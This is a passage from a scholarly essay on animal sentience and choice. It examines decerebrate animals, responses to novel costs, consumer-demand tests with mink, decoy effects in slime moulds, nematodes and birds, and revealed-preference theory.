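Björn Merker disputed the assumption that consciousness requires the cerebrum. He argued in 2007 that an upper brainstem system, which includes the superior colliculi and nearby parts of the midbrain and diencephalon, can support consciousness without a cortex. If he is right, some of the animals that Mason and Lavery treat as insentient may have feelings.

The word "decerebrate" covers several operations that remove different parts of the brain. Some of the cats in Mason and Lavery's review had lost both the midbrain and the forebrain. They slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, then learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. The pigeons had lost only the telencephalon, which consists of the cerebral hemispheres and does not include the thalamus or midbrain. They learned to peck a key when a light signalled that pecking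 would produce food.

| Preparation | What it has lost | What it has learned or done | Could it be conscious on Merker's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal rat, hind part of the body | all connection with the brain | holds up a leg to avoid shocks | no |
| Cat with a low cut | forebrain and midbrain | learns which tone predicts a shock | no |
| Decerebrate rat | cerebrum and diencephalon, sometimes the superior colliculi | takes more sucrose when hungry | doubtful |
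| Pigeon without a telencephalon | cerebral hemispheres | pecks when a light signals food | yes |
| Decorticate rat | cerebral cortex | learns to escape to a platform | yes |

Merker's view therefore weakens the exclusion argument less than it first seems to. It doesn't affect the results from spinal rats and low-cut cats, so a learned response to a warning sound or a change in the timing of a reflex is still not evidence of sentience. The ordinary decerebrate rat has lost a large part of the system that Merker considers essential, and may have lost the superior colliculi as well. The case is less clear for the rats that learned to stay put on the slope. The original paper's title describes them as lacking the telencephalon and thalamus, but other parts of the diencephalon may have survived.

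The two views conflict most clearly over the pigeons. Mason and Lavery's assumption implies that learning to peck only when a light signals food does not require sentience. But if Merker is right, the pigeons may have been sentient while they learned, so the result does not show that such learning can occur without sentience.

Decorticate mammals are a harder case for anyone who ties consciousness to the cortex alone. Merker (2007) describes rats that lost their cortex soon after birth and grew up to feed, groom, play, mate and defend themselves. Mason and Lavery leave decorticate animals out of their group of insentient subjects. They note that researchers must anaesthetise these animals for further surgery, whereas most authorities consider decerebrate mammals to be free of pain. Anyone who thinks the cortex is necessary for consciousness would also have to reject everything decorticate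 rats can do, including escape to a platform, as evidence of consciousness.

Rats probably need the forebrain to revalue actions. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a region near the front of the brain, could learn to work for food but did not adjust their behavior when that food lost its value. In intact rats, this adjustment therefore depends partly on the cortex, whereas hunger can change how much sucrose a rat swallows even without a forebrain. We can't infer from this what a fish or a bee would need, since neither has a mammalian cortex and either might have evolved another way to do the same thing.

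## Responding to a cost never met before

All animals that eat get hungry, so natural selection has had many chances to adjust how hungry animals respond to danger. Training can likewise adjust how an animal responds to a conflict that an experimenter presents repeatedly. In both cases the animal may follow a ready-made rule, such as "ignore weak shocks when short of food", without comparing cost and reward at the time. No such rule exists for a conflict that neither the animal nor its ancestors have met. If the animal still accepts the new cost for a large reward but not for a small one, it seems to have worked out its response on the spot.

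A sensible response to a new conflict is good evidence against a stored list of responses, but much weaker evidence against fixed weighting. Suppose an animal has to deal with ten needs and dangers, each of which can take five levels. There are 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 10 million, and no animal could inherit or learn a separate response to each. But fixed weighting needs only ten weights, and it produces a response to every combination, including those the animal has never met.

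### Farnsworth and Elwood's hypothesis

Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, connect novelty with the function of pain. An animal that follows preset rules has no use for pain, because the rules already determine whether it guards an injury or goes on fighting. But some animals may predict the outcome of each available action and choose the best one. Such an animal could neglect an injury, so it benefits from something that gives the injury great weight but still lets a more urgent need, such as escape, override it. They propose that pain does this, using a common currency like Cabanac's pleasure. They call the ability to choose by predicted outcome anticipatory behavioural autonomy, and argue that only animals with this ability should be expected to feel pain.

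Farnsworth and Elwood suggest testing for this ability with trade-offs in novel situations, where a preset rule might produce the wrong response. They also expect an animal that evaluates outcomes to be hard to predict from the stimulus alone. This is less convincing. If an animal weighs outcomes consistently, an experimenter who has measured its weights should be able to predict its choices in new situations, which is the purpose of the trade-off surface that Balasko and Cabanac fitted for rats. An animal that acts at random would be harder to predict than one that evaluates outcomes. Farnsworth and Elwood do require the choice to be rational and not random, but this means their test depends on the trade-off rather than on unpredictability.

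Farnsworth and Elwood's contrast between free choice and following an algorithm is also hard to maintain. In one mechanism they describe, neural networks learn to predict how good or bad each action's outcome will be, and hormones carry the result to the rest of the body. This is also an algorithm, although it computes a response from predicted outcomes instead of looking one up. The hypothesis can be restated in those terms, but it still has to explain why the weight given to an injury must be felt. They answer that a feeling is simply what it is like for an animal when its internal model of itself is in a certain state. A novel trade-off might show that an animal predicts outcomes, but it could not show that this account of feeling is correct.

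### Four grades of novelty

A cost can be new to an animal in at least four ways:

- A new intensity of a known cost: a bee that has used feeders at 45 °C finds one at 50 °C.
- A new combination of known costs: a rat that has met cold and bitterness separately has to put up with both to get food.
- A new stimulus that drives an old warning pathway: a synthetic chemical activates receptors that evolved to detect acid.
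- A cost that the animal must understand from its consequences: using a feeder closes the door to the nest an hour later. Nothing about the feeder itself is unpleasant, so no warning pathway responds to it.

A synthetic irritant is less familiar to an animal than cold and bitterness together, but it may be easier to handle, because a circuit that already responds to acid can respond to the irritant in the same way.

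Most of the experiments that Farnsworth and Elwood cite do not meet the most demanding grade. In Millsopp and Laming's experiment, goldfish shifted from trying to feed towards escaping as the shocks got stronger. After the first shock, a stronger one is only a new intensity of a cost the fish had already met, and a reflex that grows with the strength of the stimulus could produce the shift.

Electric shock may be a weaker test of novelty in crabs than it looks. Their ancestors would rarely if ever have met it, but electric current can excite nerve fibres directly, so a shock may act through the same nociceptors as a wound and produce a signal that crabs have already evolved to respond to. Combining shock with the smell of a predator also adds less novelty than it seems to, because crabs must often have been injured with a predator nearby and could have evolved a tendency to stay in the shell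 when that happened.

Bumblebees have probably not evolved a rule for flowers that are both very sweet and harmfully hot. However, many of the visits that Gibbons and colleagues counted came after the bees had learned which colours went with heat. Only a bee's first choices after discovering the heat would show how it handled the conflict before it had much practice.

Farnsworth and Elwood also mention crayfish that Puri and Faulkes touched briefly with a hot soldering iron. Some withdrew, but others grabbed the shaft of the iron. Crayfish have not evolved a response to soldering irons, but heat is an old danger, and crayfish already use their claws against attackers. The animals also had nothing to gain by tolerating the heat, so they faced no trade-off.

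An experiment by Sonoda and colleagues comes closest to testing how animals respond to a cost they must understand from its consequences. Land-dwelling hermit crabs walked along a corridor with obstacles and turned their shells to avoid hitting them. With plastic plates extending their shells, the crabs turned further on their first attempt and got through without a collision. They had therefore adjusted to a collision that had not yet happened. But hermit crabs move into new shells throughout their lives, so natural selection may have prepared them to adjust to an unfamiliar size. The experiment is evidence of prediction, but again the crabs did not have to give up one good to get another.

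### Paying an arbitrary price

In consumer-demand studies, an animal must complete a task the experimenter has chosen, such as pushing a weighted door, to reach something it wants. Animals have no evolved rule for weighted doors, so these studies might seem to provide the novelty that other experiments lack.

The method grew out of attempts to measure what farm animals need. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, found that hens preferred an outside run to a battery cage, although their previous experience strongly influenced the choice. She then set the run against food and companions to see how strong the preference was. In *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (1981), hens that normally preferred larger cages entered cages so small they could hardly turn around, to get litter on the floor. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*,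 proposed using the effort or sacrifice an animal will make as an index of how it feels about a situation. If an animal keeps working for something as it becomes harder to get, she argued, withholding it is very likely to cause suffering.

Economists describe this persistence with the elasticity of demand. If a rise in price from P₁ to P₂ reduces consumption from Q₁ to Q₂, then

elasticity = −log(Q₂ / Q₁) / log(P₂ / P₁).

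Suppose the weight of a door doubles from 0.25 kg to 0.5 kg. If visits to a pool fall from 40 a day to 32, the elasticity is 0.32. If visits to a toy fall from 40 to 10, the elasticity is 2. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is below 1, as it is for the pool. The total weight the animal pushes each day then rises as the door gets heavier, here from 40 × 0.25 = 10 kg to 32 × 0.5 = 16 kg.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied the method to 16 farm-raised mink. Their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes a cage connected to seven compartments, including a water pool, a second nest site, toys and an empty space. The researchers added weights of 0 to 1.25 kg to the entrance doors and kept each weight for seven days. The pool had the most inelastic demand, and the mink pushed the heaviest weights to reach it. Blocking access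 to the pool for 24 hours raised the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine by 34%, compared with 50% for blocking access to food. Mink that became more active without the pool also tended to have larger rises in cortisol, so the rise may partly reflect exertion.

These mink had never encountered open water before the study, according to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming. They had two days of free access to all the compartments and learned to push the doors. If the weights then rose in order, a mink first met the 1.25 kg door after five weeks with lighter ones, so it faced a higher level of a cost it already knew. The door was artificial, but the cost it imposed was physical effort, which every mink has experienced. The pool was the most novel part of the experiment, but it was the reward rather than a cost.

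Elasticity also imperfectly measures how much an animal wants something. Kirkden, Edwards and Broom (2003), in *A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand*, object that it ignores how much effort the animal must spend to maintain its consumption. Suppose that doubling the weight of the doors from 0.25 kg to 0.5 kg cut a mink's daily visits to a pool from 40 to 32, and to another compartment from 5 to 4. Both would have an elasticity of 0.32, but the mink would push a total of 16 kg a day for the pool and only 2 kg for the other compartment. *Using economic techniques*, a summary of four years of work with mink, reports that the effort already needed to reach a resource influenced its elasticity. If reaching the pool takes as much effort as pushing a 1 kg door, the same doubling of the door's weight raises the total effort by only 20%. Demand for the pool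 would then look less elastic than it is.

Consumer-demand studies are therefore better at measuring the strength of a motivation than at showing how an animal deals with a new cost. A mink that assigned fixed weights to effort, swimming and toys could produce all the results above.

### Flexibility as a model of consciousness

Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, choose novelty as a test of consciousness that is neither too strict nor too lenient. A test for slow, rule-based deliberation would exclude most animals. A test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone predicts a puff of air despite a gap between the two, would include too many. In one experiment, people learned this connection only if they were aware of it, but later researchers found such learning with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state.

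Between these extremes, Droege and colleagues consider flexible response the best model for demonstrating animal consciousness. They define flexibility as the ability to adapt both goals and actions to the situation, which an animal can demonstrate by responding appropriately to a novel situation. Their main example is an experiment with male cichlid fish. An observer fish watched A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E, and then had to choose between B and D as an opponent. It had never seen B fight D, but it chose D, the weaker fish.

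B and D had each won once and lost once, so the observer could not choose between them by counting victories. Droege and colleagues attribute the choice to inferential reasoning, but the observer could also have kept a running score for each fish, without reasoning through the sequence. If a fish's score drops less for losing to a strong opponent than for losing to a weak one, repeated fights will leave B with a higher score than D.

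Droege and colleagues do not always count using old knowledge in a new place as flexibility. Goldfish can use landmarks outside the tank to find food in an unfamiliar maze, but the researchers call this variability because the fish only reapply what they have learned. A flexible fish would give up a successful route when a better one appeared. The researchers planned to test this with zebrafish in a maze with three equally long routes. In preliminary trials with 12 fish, 50% of choices were for the first turn, 42% for the last and 8% for the middle one. The researchers intended to turn the middle route into a shortcut and let some fish see the maze from above before they entered it.

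Droege and colleagues connect flexibility with consciousness because of Droege's Temporal Representation Theory, which holds that consciousness represents the present moment so that an animal can act flexibly. Past training determines a single response in simple conditioning, whereas in flexible action it is one factor in an assessment of the present situation. If the theory is right, new situations are a good place to look for consciousness, because past training does not determine what to do in them. But the theory still needs an argument that a representation of the present must be experienced. Droege and colleagues leave the full argument to other work and want converging evidence from several tests.

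### Two costs learned separately

The main objection to treating novelty as a mark of flexible trade-offs is that an animal may respond to a new situation as it would to the most similar one it knows, which can look like weighing the costs and benefits afresh. A rat that has learned to cross a cold tunnel for sugar may cross a tunnel that is both cold and difficult because it looks like the old one. Scientists often follow Morgan's Canon and prefer the simpler explanation, but Droege and colleagues argue that the canon should not decide every case. An experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite choices would be more informative.

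Suppose a rat learns in one apparatus that stripes mark a cold tunnel, and in another that a certain smell marks a heavy door. Behind each obstacle is a 40% sugar solution, and a 25% solution is always available without any obstacle. The experimenter adjusts the obstacles until the rat treats the cold as equal to 10 percentage points of sugar and the door as equal to 8. The 40% solution is then worth

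- 40 − 10 = 30 behind the cold tunnel,
- 40 − 8 = 32 behind the heavy door,
- 40 − 10 − 8 = 22 behind both.

The freely available solution is worth 25, so the rat should accept either obstacle alone but refuse the two together. In the test, it meets the stripes and the smell together for the first time and must choose before it feels the cold or touches the door. A rat that copies its response to the most similar earlier case will accept, because it has accepted each obstacle alone, whereas a rat that combines the deterrent effects of the two obstacles will refuse.

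Some rats might refuse only because the combination of obstacles is unfamiliar. A second group should therefore learn about milder obstacles that subtract 6 and 5 points, leaving the 40% solution worth 29 points when it is behind both. The combination is just as unfamiliar to these rats, but they should accept it. Each rat provides only one observation, because after its first choice it has had practice with the combination, so the experiment needs many rats.

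Even the predicted refusal might come from adding up two learned tendencies, to avoid the stripes and to avoid the smell, without considering what lies behind them. Warming some of the rats before the test could help rule this out. If the cold then subtracts only 2 points, the solution behind both obstacles is worth 30, and a rat that evaluates outcomes should accept it. Warming should not change a trained tendency to avoid stripes. The rats might first need to feel similar cold while warm, in a tunnel without stripes, although the salt-cue experiment suggests that this is not always necessary.

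The cichlid experiment is the closest existing case, because the observer fish saw the fights separately and compared B with D for the first time at the test. But the choice involved only one kind of cost, the risk of fighting a stronger opponent, so the fish did not have to combine two kinds of cost or weigh them against a reward.

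## Context effects and decoys, from slime moulds to primates

A hermit crab is less likely to abandon its shell after a shock if it smells a predator, and a shore crab is more likely to enter a shelter where it gets shocked if the light outside is bright. In both cases the circumstances change what the options are worth, and researchers cite this dependence on context as a sign of flexibility. But psychologists and economists also use "context" to mean the other options available. A bee shows a context effect in this second sense if its preference between two feeders changes when an experimenter adds a third, worse one. Researchers call the worse feeder a decoy and usually call the change in preference irrational.

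Let v(A, s) be the value of option A in circumstances s. An animal is sensitive to circumstances if v(A, s) changes when a predator arrives. For any given s, A still has a single value, whatever other options are available. If decoys affect the animal, the value also depends on the menu of options, M, and becomes v(A, s, M).

The two senses can overlap. According to *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can look inconsistent if its current options indicate what food will be available soon. Suppose an animal has ten minutes to feed before dark. A nut takes ten minutes to open and provides 6 units of energy, and a berry takes five minutes and provides 4. With one of each, the animal should take the nut. If there is also a poorer berry that takes five minutes and provides 2.5 units, the two berries together provide 6.5, so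 the animal should start with the better berry. An observer who recorded only first choices would see the animal switch from the nut to the better berry when the poorer berry was added, even though it was getting as much food as it could in both cases.

### The rules a decoy can break

Economists call a chooser rational if its preferences are consistent, whatever it prefers. One requirement is independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that an inferior third option should not affect the preference between two others. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, distinguish a strong version, the constant-ratio rule, from a weaker one, regularity. Under the constant-ratio rule, the ratio of choices between the two original options should stay the same when a third is added. Under regularity, neither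 original option's share of all choices should increase.

Suppose an animal divides 100 choices equally between A and B, and the experimenter then adds a decoy, C:

| Choices of A, B and C | Constant ratio of A to B? | Regularity? |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 10 | kept | kept |
| 50, 40, 10 | broken | kept |
| 60, 30, 10 | broken | broken |

The middle row is weak evidence of a decoy effect if the choices come from a group. Suppose 50 animals like A best, 40 like B best, and 10 like C best and B second. Without C, the last 10 choose B, and the group splits evenly between A and B. With C, 50 choose A, 40 choose B and 10 choose C, although no animal has changed its ranking.

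No mixture of fixed rankings can produce the last row. If each animal keeps its ranking, adding C can only take choices away from A and B, but here A has gained ten. The same is true of a single animal whose ranking varies from moment to moment, as long as the variation does not depend on whether C is present. Breaking regularity is therefore much better evidence that the decoy changed how the animal responded to A and B.

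### Food, light and decoys in a slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It spreads out in a sheet, sends a network of veins towards food, and can feed in several places at once. Light damages it, so an experimenter can test whether it will accept exposure to light to get food, much as others have tested whether animals will accept heat to get sugar.

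Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, gave slime moulds a choice between a rich and a poor patch of food. When both patches were in the shade, every mould chose the richer one, however small the difference and whether or not the mould had been starved. When the richer patch was in the light, the moulds chose it only if it was much richer. In their review *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, Beekman and Latty (2015) wrote that its food had to be five times as concentrated.

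*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition, points out that a slime mould could make most choices between options that differ in only one respect by moving towards the stronger signal. It could choose between two shaded foods this way, but choosing between food and shade requires it to combine two opposing influences.

*Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* (Latty and Beekman, 2010) reports that slime moulds ranked foods consistently when offered them in pairs: if they preferred one food to a second and the second to a third, they also preferred the first to the third. Adding an inferior option, or decoy, nevertheless changed their preferences. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the moulds chose about equally between a shaded food with 3% oatmeal and a brightly lit one with 5%. When the researchers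 added a shaded food with 1% oatmeal, few moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the shaded 3% food and around 20% the lit one. The decoy raised the shaded 3% food's share from about half, which violates regularity as well as the constant-ratio rule.

The even split in the first part of this experiment doesn't fit the fivefold figure in the review, since the lit food was less than twice as rich as the shaded food. The moulds' exchange rate between food and shade may have differed between the experiments. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the decoy effect in starved moulds, and starved moulds may accept more light for the same food.

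Latty and Beekman conclude that slime moulds compare options with one another instead of giving each an absolute value. In their review, they also report a simpler explanation from Nicolis and colleagues, who attribute the effect to positive feedback. When a vein touches food, more fluid flows through it, and it thickens at the expense of others. Once one vein is well established, a vein to a better food may never catch up, and this dependence on early events grows with the number of foods. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats positive feedback as a rule of thumb that works in some environments and fails in others.

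Such a process is more like a race to a threshold than a comparison of values. But a race between independent runners would obey regularity, because an extra runner can only take wins from the others. The veins can break regularity because they share fluid, so the growth of one affects the rest. On its own, the shared fluid explains the less reliable outcomes with a third food better than it explains the shaded food's large gain.

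Researchers are still working out how the fluid produces a decision. ScienceAlert's *Physicists discover how slime mold makes decisions without a brain* reports a 2026 experiment in which Schick and colleagues enclosed starved moulds in dark shapes surrounded by blue light. The moulds explored the boundary, then broke out along the shape's longest axis. The experiment studied how the cell moves its mass and did not test decoys.

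### Odours that interfere with one another

Researchers can trace decoy effects in the nematode *C. elegans* to particular neurons. The worm weighs an odour against danger when it crosses a barrier, but in decoy experiments all the options are attractive odours. In *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (2019), Cohen, Teichman and colleagues put 200 to 400 worms on a plate with two odours and counted how many reached each. They then added a third odour at various concentrations.

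In most combinations, the third odour did not affect the preference between the first two. The exceptions occurred mainly when the third odour acted on a neuron that detected the preferred odour but not the other. Two neurons called AWC detect benzaldehyde, and a different pair detects pyrazine. Butanone excites only one of the AWC neurons. Adding butanone made worms less likely to choose benzaldehyde over pyrazine, and mutants in which both AWC neurons detect butanone reversed their preference at a lower concentration.

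Cohen and colleagues considered whether the worms might have a good reason to change their preference, for example if benzaldehyde and butanone together signalled something harmful in the wild. But worms were more attracted to a mixture of the two than to benzaldehyde alone. The researchers therefore regard the effect as a limitation of the worm's sensory system.

In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) searched for inconsistency on a larger scale, with 378 pairs of stimuli. Worms usually preferred whichever stimulus was more attractive by itself. For one set of three odours, though, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking, so the researchers retested the few worms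 that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Those worms now preferred diacetyl, which suggests that they had no stable ranking.

Diacetyl seems to cause this cycle by changing the worm's response to trimethylthiazole. A moderate background of diacetyl turned attraction to trimethylthiazole into avoidance, but the reverse did not happen. Mutants without the diacetyl receptor remained attracted to trimethylthiazole.

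The same group found a decoy effect that closely matches the last row of the table. Worms chose isoamyl alcohol over diacetyl by about two to one. When a decoy, trimethylthiazole, was also present, only about 10% of worms chose it, but diacetyl's share rose from about a third to roughly 60%, and isoamyl alcohol's fell to roughly 30%.

These reversals are rare. Among 243 sets of three different stimuli that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3% produced a full cycle. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) describes worms as choosing between foods as if they were maximising economic utility. A worm can therefore choose consistently until two stimuli converge on the same neuron.

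### Divisive normalisation

Cohen and colleagues explain their results with divisive normalisation, in which a neuron's response to one stimulus is divided by a measure of everything else acting on it. Sensory systems often adjust their sensitivity in this way. If Iᵢ is the strength of stimulus i, the response is

Rᵢ = Iᵢ / (σ + ΣIⱼ),

where the sum covers all the stimuli that the neuron detects, including i itself, and σ is a constant that determines how quickly the response levels off.

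Suppose first that all the options share one denominator. Let σ be 10, and let A and B have strengths of 40 and 30. Their responses are 40/80 = 0.5 and 30/80 = 0.375, a difference of 0.125. Adding a third option with a strength of 20 raises the denominator to 100, and the responses fall to 0.4 and 0.3. A is still ahead of B, but by only 0.1. If the noise stays the same, the chooser will mistakenly pick B over A more often.

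The worm's odours do not all share a denominator, and this allows a decoy to reverse a preference. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both detect odour A and contribute equally to its value, while neuron 3 detects only odour B. Let A have a strength of 30 and B a strength of 20, with σ still 10. Then

- R(A) = ½ × 30/40 + ½ × 30/40 = 0.75,
- R(B) = 20/30 ≈ 0.67,

and the worm prefers A. Now add odour C, with a strength of 20, which only neuron 1 detects:

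- R(A) = ½ × 30/60 + ½ × 30/40 = 0.625,
- R(B) = 20/30 ≈ 0.67,
- R(C) = 20/60 ≈ 0.33.

C is clearly the worst option, yet it has made B better than A. If the worm rarely chooses C, B's share rises from less than half to more than half, which breaks regularity. The worm never compares A with C or considers what either would be worth.

All the violations that Cohen and colleagues had found involved the AWC neuron that detects butanone, but the model predicted that the other AWC neuron should also produce a weak violation. They tested this with a combination of odours chosen for the purpose and found the effect, but only at the highest concentration of the third odour.

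Divisive normalisation is a less certain explanation of choices in larger brains. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported in 2013 that monkeys and people chose less accurately between two good options when a third option was more valuable, as the model with a shared denominator predicts. Gluth and colleagues did not find the effect in people in two preregistered experiments published in 2020, one of which was a direct replication. More valuable third options did attract people's gaze, which supports an explanation based on attention. These null results do not affect the evidence from worms, where odours interfere with each other in identified neurons.

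### A decoy that changes how hungry the animal is

Animals usually have to learn about options by trying them, whereas people can be told what they are. If the options are foods, an animal learning about a decoy also eats it, which may change how hungry it is by the time of the test. Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested whether this could explain apparent decoy effects in starlings.

The birds chose between a large amount of food after a long delay and a small amount after a short delay. Both options provided 0.5 units of food per second of delay. Two decoys, one with a large amount of food and one with a small amount, each provided only 0.25 units per second. The birds had to wait 60 seconds between chances to feed, which made meal size matter much more to their total intake.

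For example, five units after 10 seconds and one unit after 2 seconds both provide 0.5 units per second of delay. When we include the 60-second wait, the large option provides 5/70 ≈ 0.071 units per second and the small one 1/62 ≈ 0.016. A large decoy of five units after 20 seconds provides 5/80 ≈ 0.063, almost four times the rate of the better small option. Starlings trained with the large decoy would therefore have eaten more than starlings trained with the small one.

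Schuck-Paim and colleagues first reproduced this difference in intake without the decoys by giving the birds extra food. The birds preferred the large, slow option more strongly when they had eaten less. The researchers then trained two groups of six starlings with the decoys. In one group, preferences tended to differ in the same direction depending on the decoy. In the other, extra food removed the difference in intake, and the researchers detected no difference in preference.

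The researchers also compared choices with and without the decoy in birds that had received the same training. If starlings value options by comparing them, the decoy's presence at the moment of choice should have affected what they chose. The researchers found no such effect in either group. The birds' choices seem to have depended instead on how much food they had got from the decoy beforehand.

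With so few birds, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none. Some of the positive results were also marginal, with P values of 0.06 for the difference between decoys and 0.049 for the one significant violation of regularity. The experiment without decoys gives clearer evidence that a difference in food intake alone can change this preference.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same explanation to rufous hummingbirds. Bateson and colleagues had offered the birds artificial flowers with either 15 microlitres of 40% sucrose or 45 microlitres of 30% sucrose. When they added a decoy with 10 microlitres of 35% sucrose, the birds preferred the 45-microlitre flowers more strongly. By Schuck-Paim and colleagues' figures, the 15-microlitre flowers provided 81.9 joules per second, the 45-microlitre flowers 92.0 and the decoy 59.5. If the birds made about a fifth of their visits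 to the decoy and divided the rest evenly, their average intake would fall from about 87 to 81 joules per second. Hungrier birds might then have concentrated on the 45-microlitre flowers, which provided the most energy.

The direction of the change supports this explanation. In people, a decoy usually increases the appeal of an option that is better than it in every respect. The 15-microlitre flowers had more and sweeter nectar than the decoy, so the decoy should have made them more appealing, but the birds shifted towards the other type. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question, which would require measuring how hungry the birds were in each condition.

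Options that are no longer available can have the same effect. In an experiment with food-hoarding gray jays, one group first chose between one raisin and three, and the other between two single raisins. The first group collected about 62 raisins on average and the second about 25. Both groups then chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where the birds presumably felt less safe. The second group was more willing to go further in. This could be a bias left over from the earlier choices, but birds with smaller stores also had more reason to take a risk.

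Hunger changes an exchange rate in all these explanations. If they are correct, the birds were responding to their internal state and had not broken any rule of consistency. Beekman and Latty also cite decoy effects that Shafir, Waite and Smith reported in honeybees and gray jays in 2002. Where animals learn about the options by feeding, experimenters need to rule out changes in hunger as the explanation.

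### Effects that feeding cannot explain

Food intake cannot account for every decoy effect. The worms in Cohen and colleagues' experiment were well fed, and a chemical anaesthetised them when they reached an odour, so they could not eat a decoy before choosing. Hemingway (2021) lists more examples in frogs and fish, and notes that the conditions that produce such effects are still poorly understood.

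Lea and Ryan played recorded male calls to female túngara frogs. The calls differed in attractiveness and in how fast they were repeated. Females preferred caller B to caller A, but preferred A to B when the researchers added an inferior caller, C. Hearing C could not have changed how well fed the females were, although it might have given them information about the males available nearby.

Results from monkeys are mixed. Parrish and colleagues reported in 2015 that a decoy affected rhesus macaques' judgements of size. The monkeys had to pick the larger of two rectangles, which could be upright or lying flat. A third, smaller rectangle improved their accuracy if it had the same orientation as the largest one and reduced it if it matched the other. A decoy can therefore affect a judgement that has a correct answer and involves no trade-off between goals. Cohen and Santos reported in 2017 that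 they found no decoy effect in capuchins choosing between food rewards.

Individual ants change their preferences when a decoy is present, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that house-hunting *Temnothorax* colonies are unaffected by decoys in some situations. A group can therefore choose more consistently than its members. Consistent choices are no better evidence of experience than inconsistent ones.

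### What a decoy effect is evidence for

A real violation of regularity rules out any model that values each option independently of the others. Under the fixed rule V = s − 1.5h, a feeder's value depends only on its own sugar and heat, so adding a third feeder cannot make it more attractive. State-dependent weights cannot explain the violation either if the animal's state stays the same. Such a formula can account for it only by including the other available options as inputs.

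But an organism can lack fixed values without consciously weighing anything. A slime mould shows a strong decoy effect, and a worm shows one because two odours interfere in a single neuron. Capuchins, which are much better candidates for sentience, showed none in Cohen and Santos's experiments. We can't judge from so few species how common the effect is in each group, but these results give no reason to think it is more common in sentient animals.

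Sensitivity to circumstances is more promising, although gating could also produce it, and may have done so when hermit crabs smelled a predator. An experimenter could test for gating by varying whether a shelter protects against the danger. Suppose a crab can choose between an open shelter and a covered one that gives weak shocks. The cover keeps out birds but not octopuses. If signs of either predator made shocks less effective, more crabs would enter the covered shelter in both cases. A crab that took account of what each shelter offered would accept the shocks only when the danger was a bird. The test would be stronger if the crabs had to learn what each sign meant.

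## Why any trade-off can be redescribed as a fixed utility function

A formula can accommodate even a decoy effect if the other available options are among its inputs. But if we may add an input whenever a formula fails, we can describe any animal as following a rule that never changes. A critic could therefore argue that the difference between fixed and flexible weighting is only a difference in how we write the rule:

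1. A rule whose weights depend on the animal's state is a fixed function with state as one of its inputs.
2. A rule whose weights depend on context is a fixed function with context as one of its inputs.
3. Whatever an animal does, it does in some state and some context.
4. So no behaviour, taken by itself, is a departure from fixed weighting.

The two feeders illustrate the first premise. A well-fed animal valued a feeder at s − 1.5h, where s was its sugar and h its excess heat, and a hungry one valued it at 2s − 1.5h. Let n be 0 when the animal is well fed and 1 when it is hungry. Then

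V = (1 + n)s − 1.5h

covers both states, and nothing in the formula changes when the animal gets hungry.

One could reply that a fixed function need not have a fixed exchange rate. Here the animal requires 1.5/(1 + n) points of sugar per degree of heat, and hunger halves that amount. But the critic can also fix the exchange rate by counting sugar as two goods. Let F be the sugar an animal gets when well fed and G the sugar it gets when hungry, so that one of them is always zero. Then

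V = F + 2G − 1.5h,

and the weights 1, 2 and −1.5 never change. The argument therefore depends on whether we may treat the same sugar in two states as two different goods.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumers on what they buy instead of on utility, which nobody can observe. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she prefers the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a finite set of such choices fits a utility function.

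*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains the condition, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A chosen basket is revealed preferred to any basket that cost no more at the time, and revealed strictly preferred to any that cost less. GARP rules out any chain of these preferences that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one strict preference.

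Suppose two rats can each press a lever ten times a day, and the experimenter changes how many presses food and water cost:

| | Price of a pellet | Price of a sip of water | Rat 1 takes | Rat 2 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 press | 2 presses | 2 pellets, 4 sips | 2 pellets, 4 sips |
| Day 2 | 2 presses | 1 press | 4 pellets, 2 sips | 1 pellet, 8 sips |

Rat 1 violates GARP because its choices reveal a strict preference for each of two baskets over the other. On both days, it used 10 presses to get the basket it chose when it could have had the other day's basket for 8.

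Rat 2 satisfies GARP. It could have afforded its day 1 basket on day 2, but its day 2 basket would have cost 17 presses on day 1, so it has revealed a preference in one direction only. Afriat's method then produces a utility function that fits both choices. With f pellets and w sips, one such function is

U = the smaller of f + 2w − 10 and 2f + w − 8.

Rat 2's basket on day 1 has a utility of 0, the highest it could get that day because f + 2w could not exceed 10. Its basket on day 2 has a utility of 2, the highest it could get under that day's limit on 2f + w.

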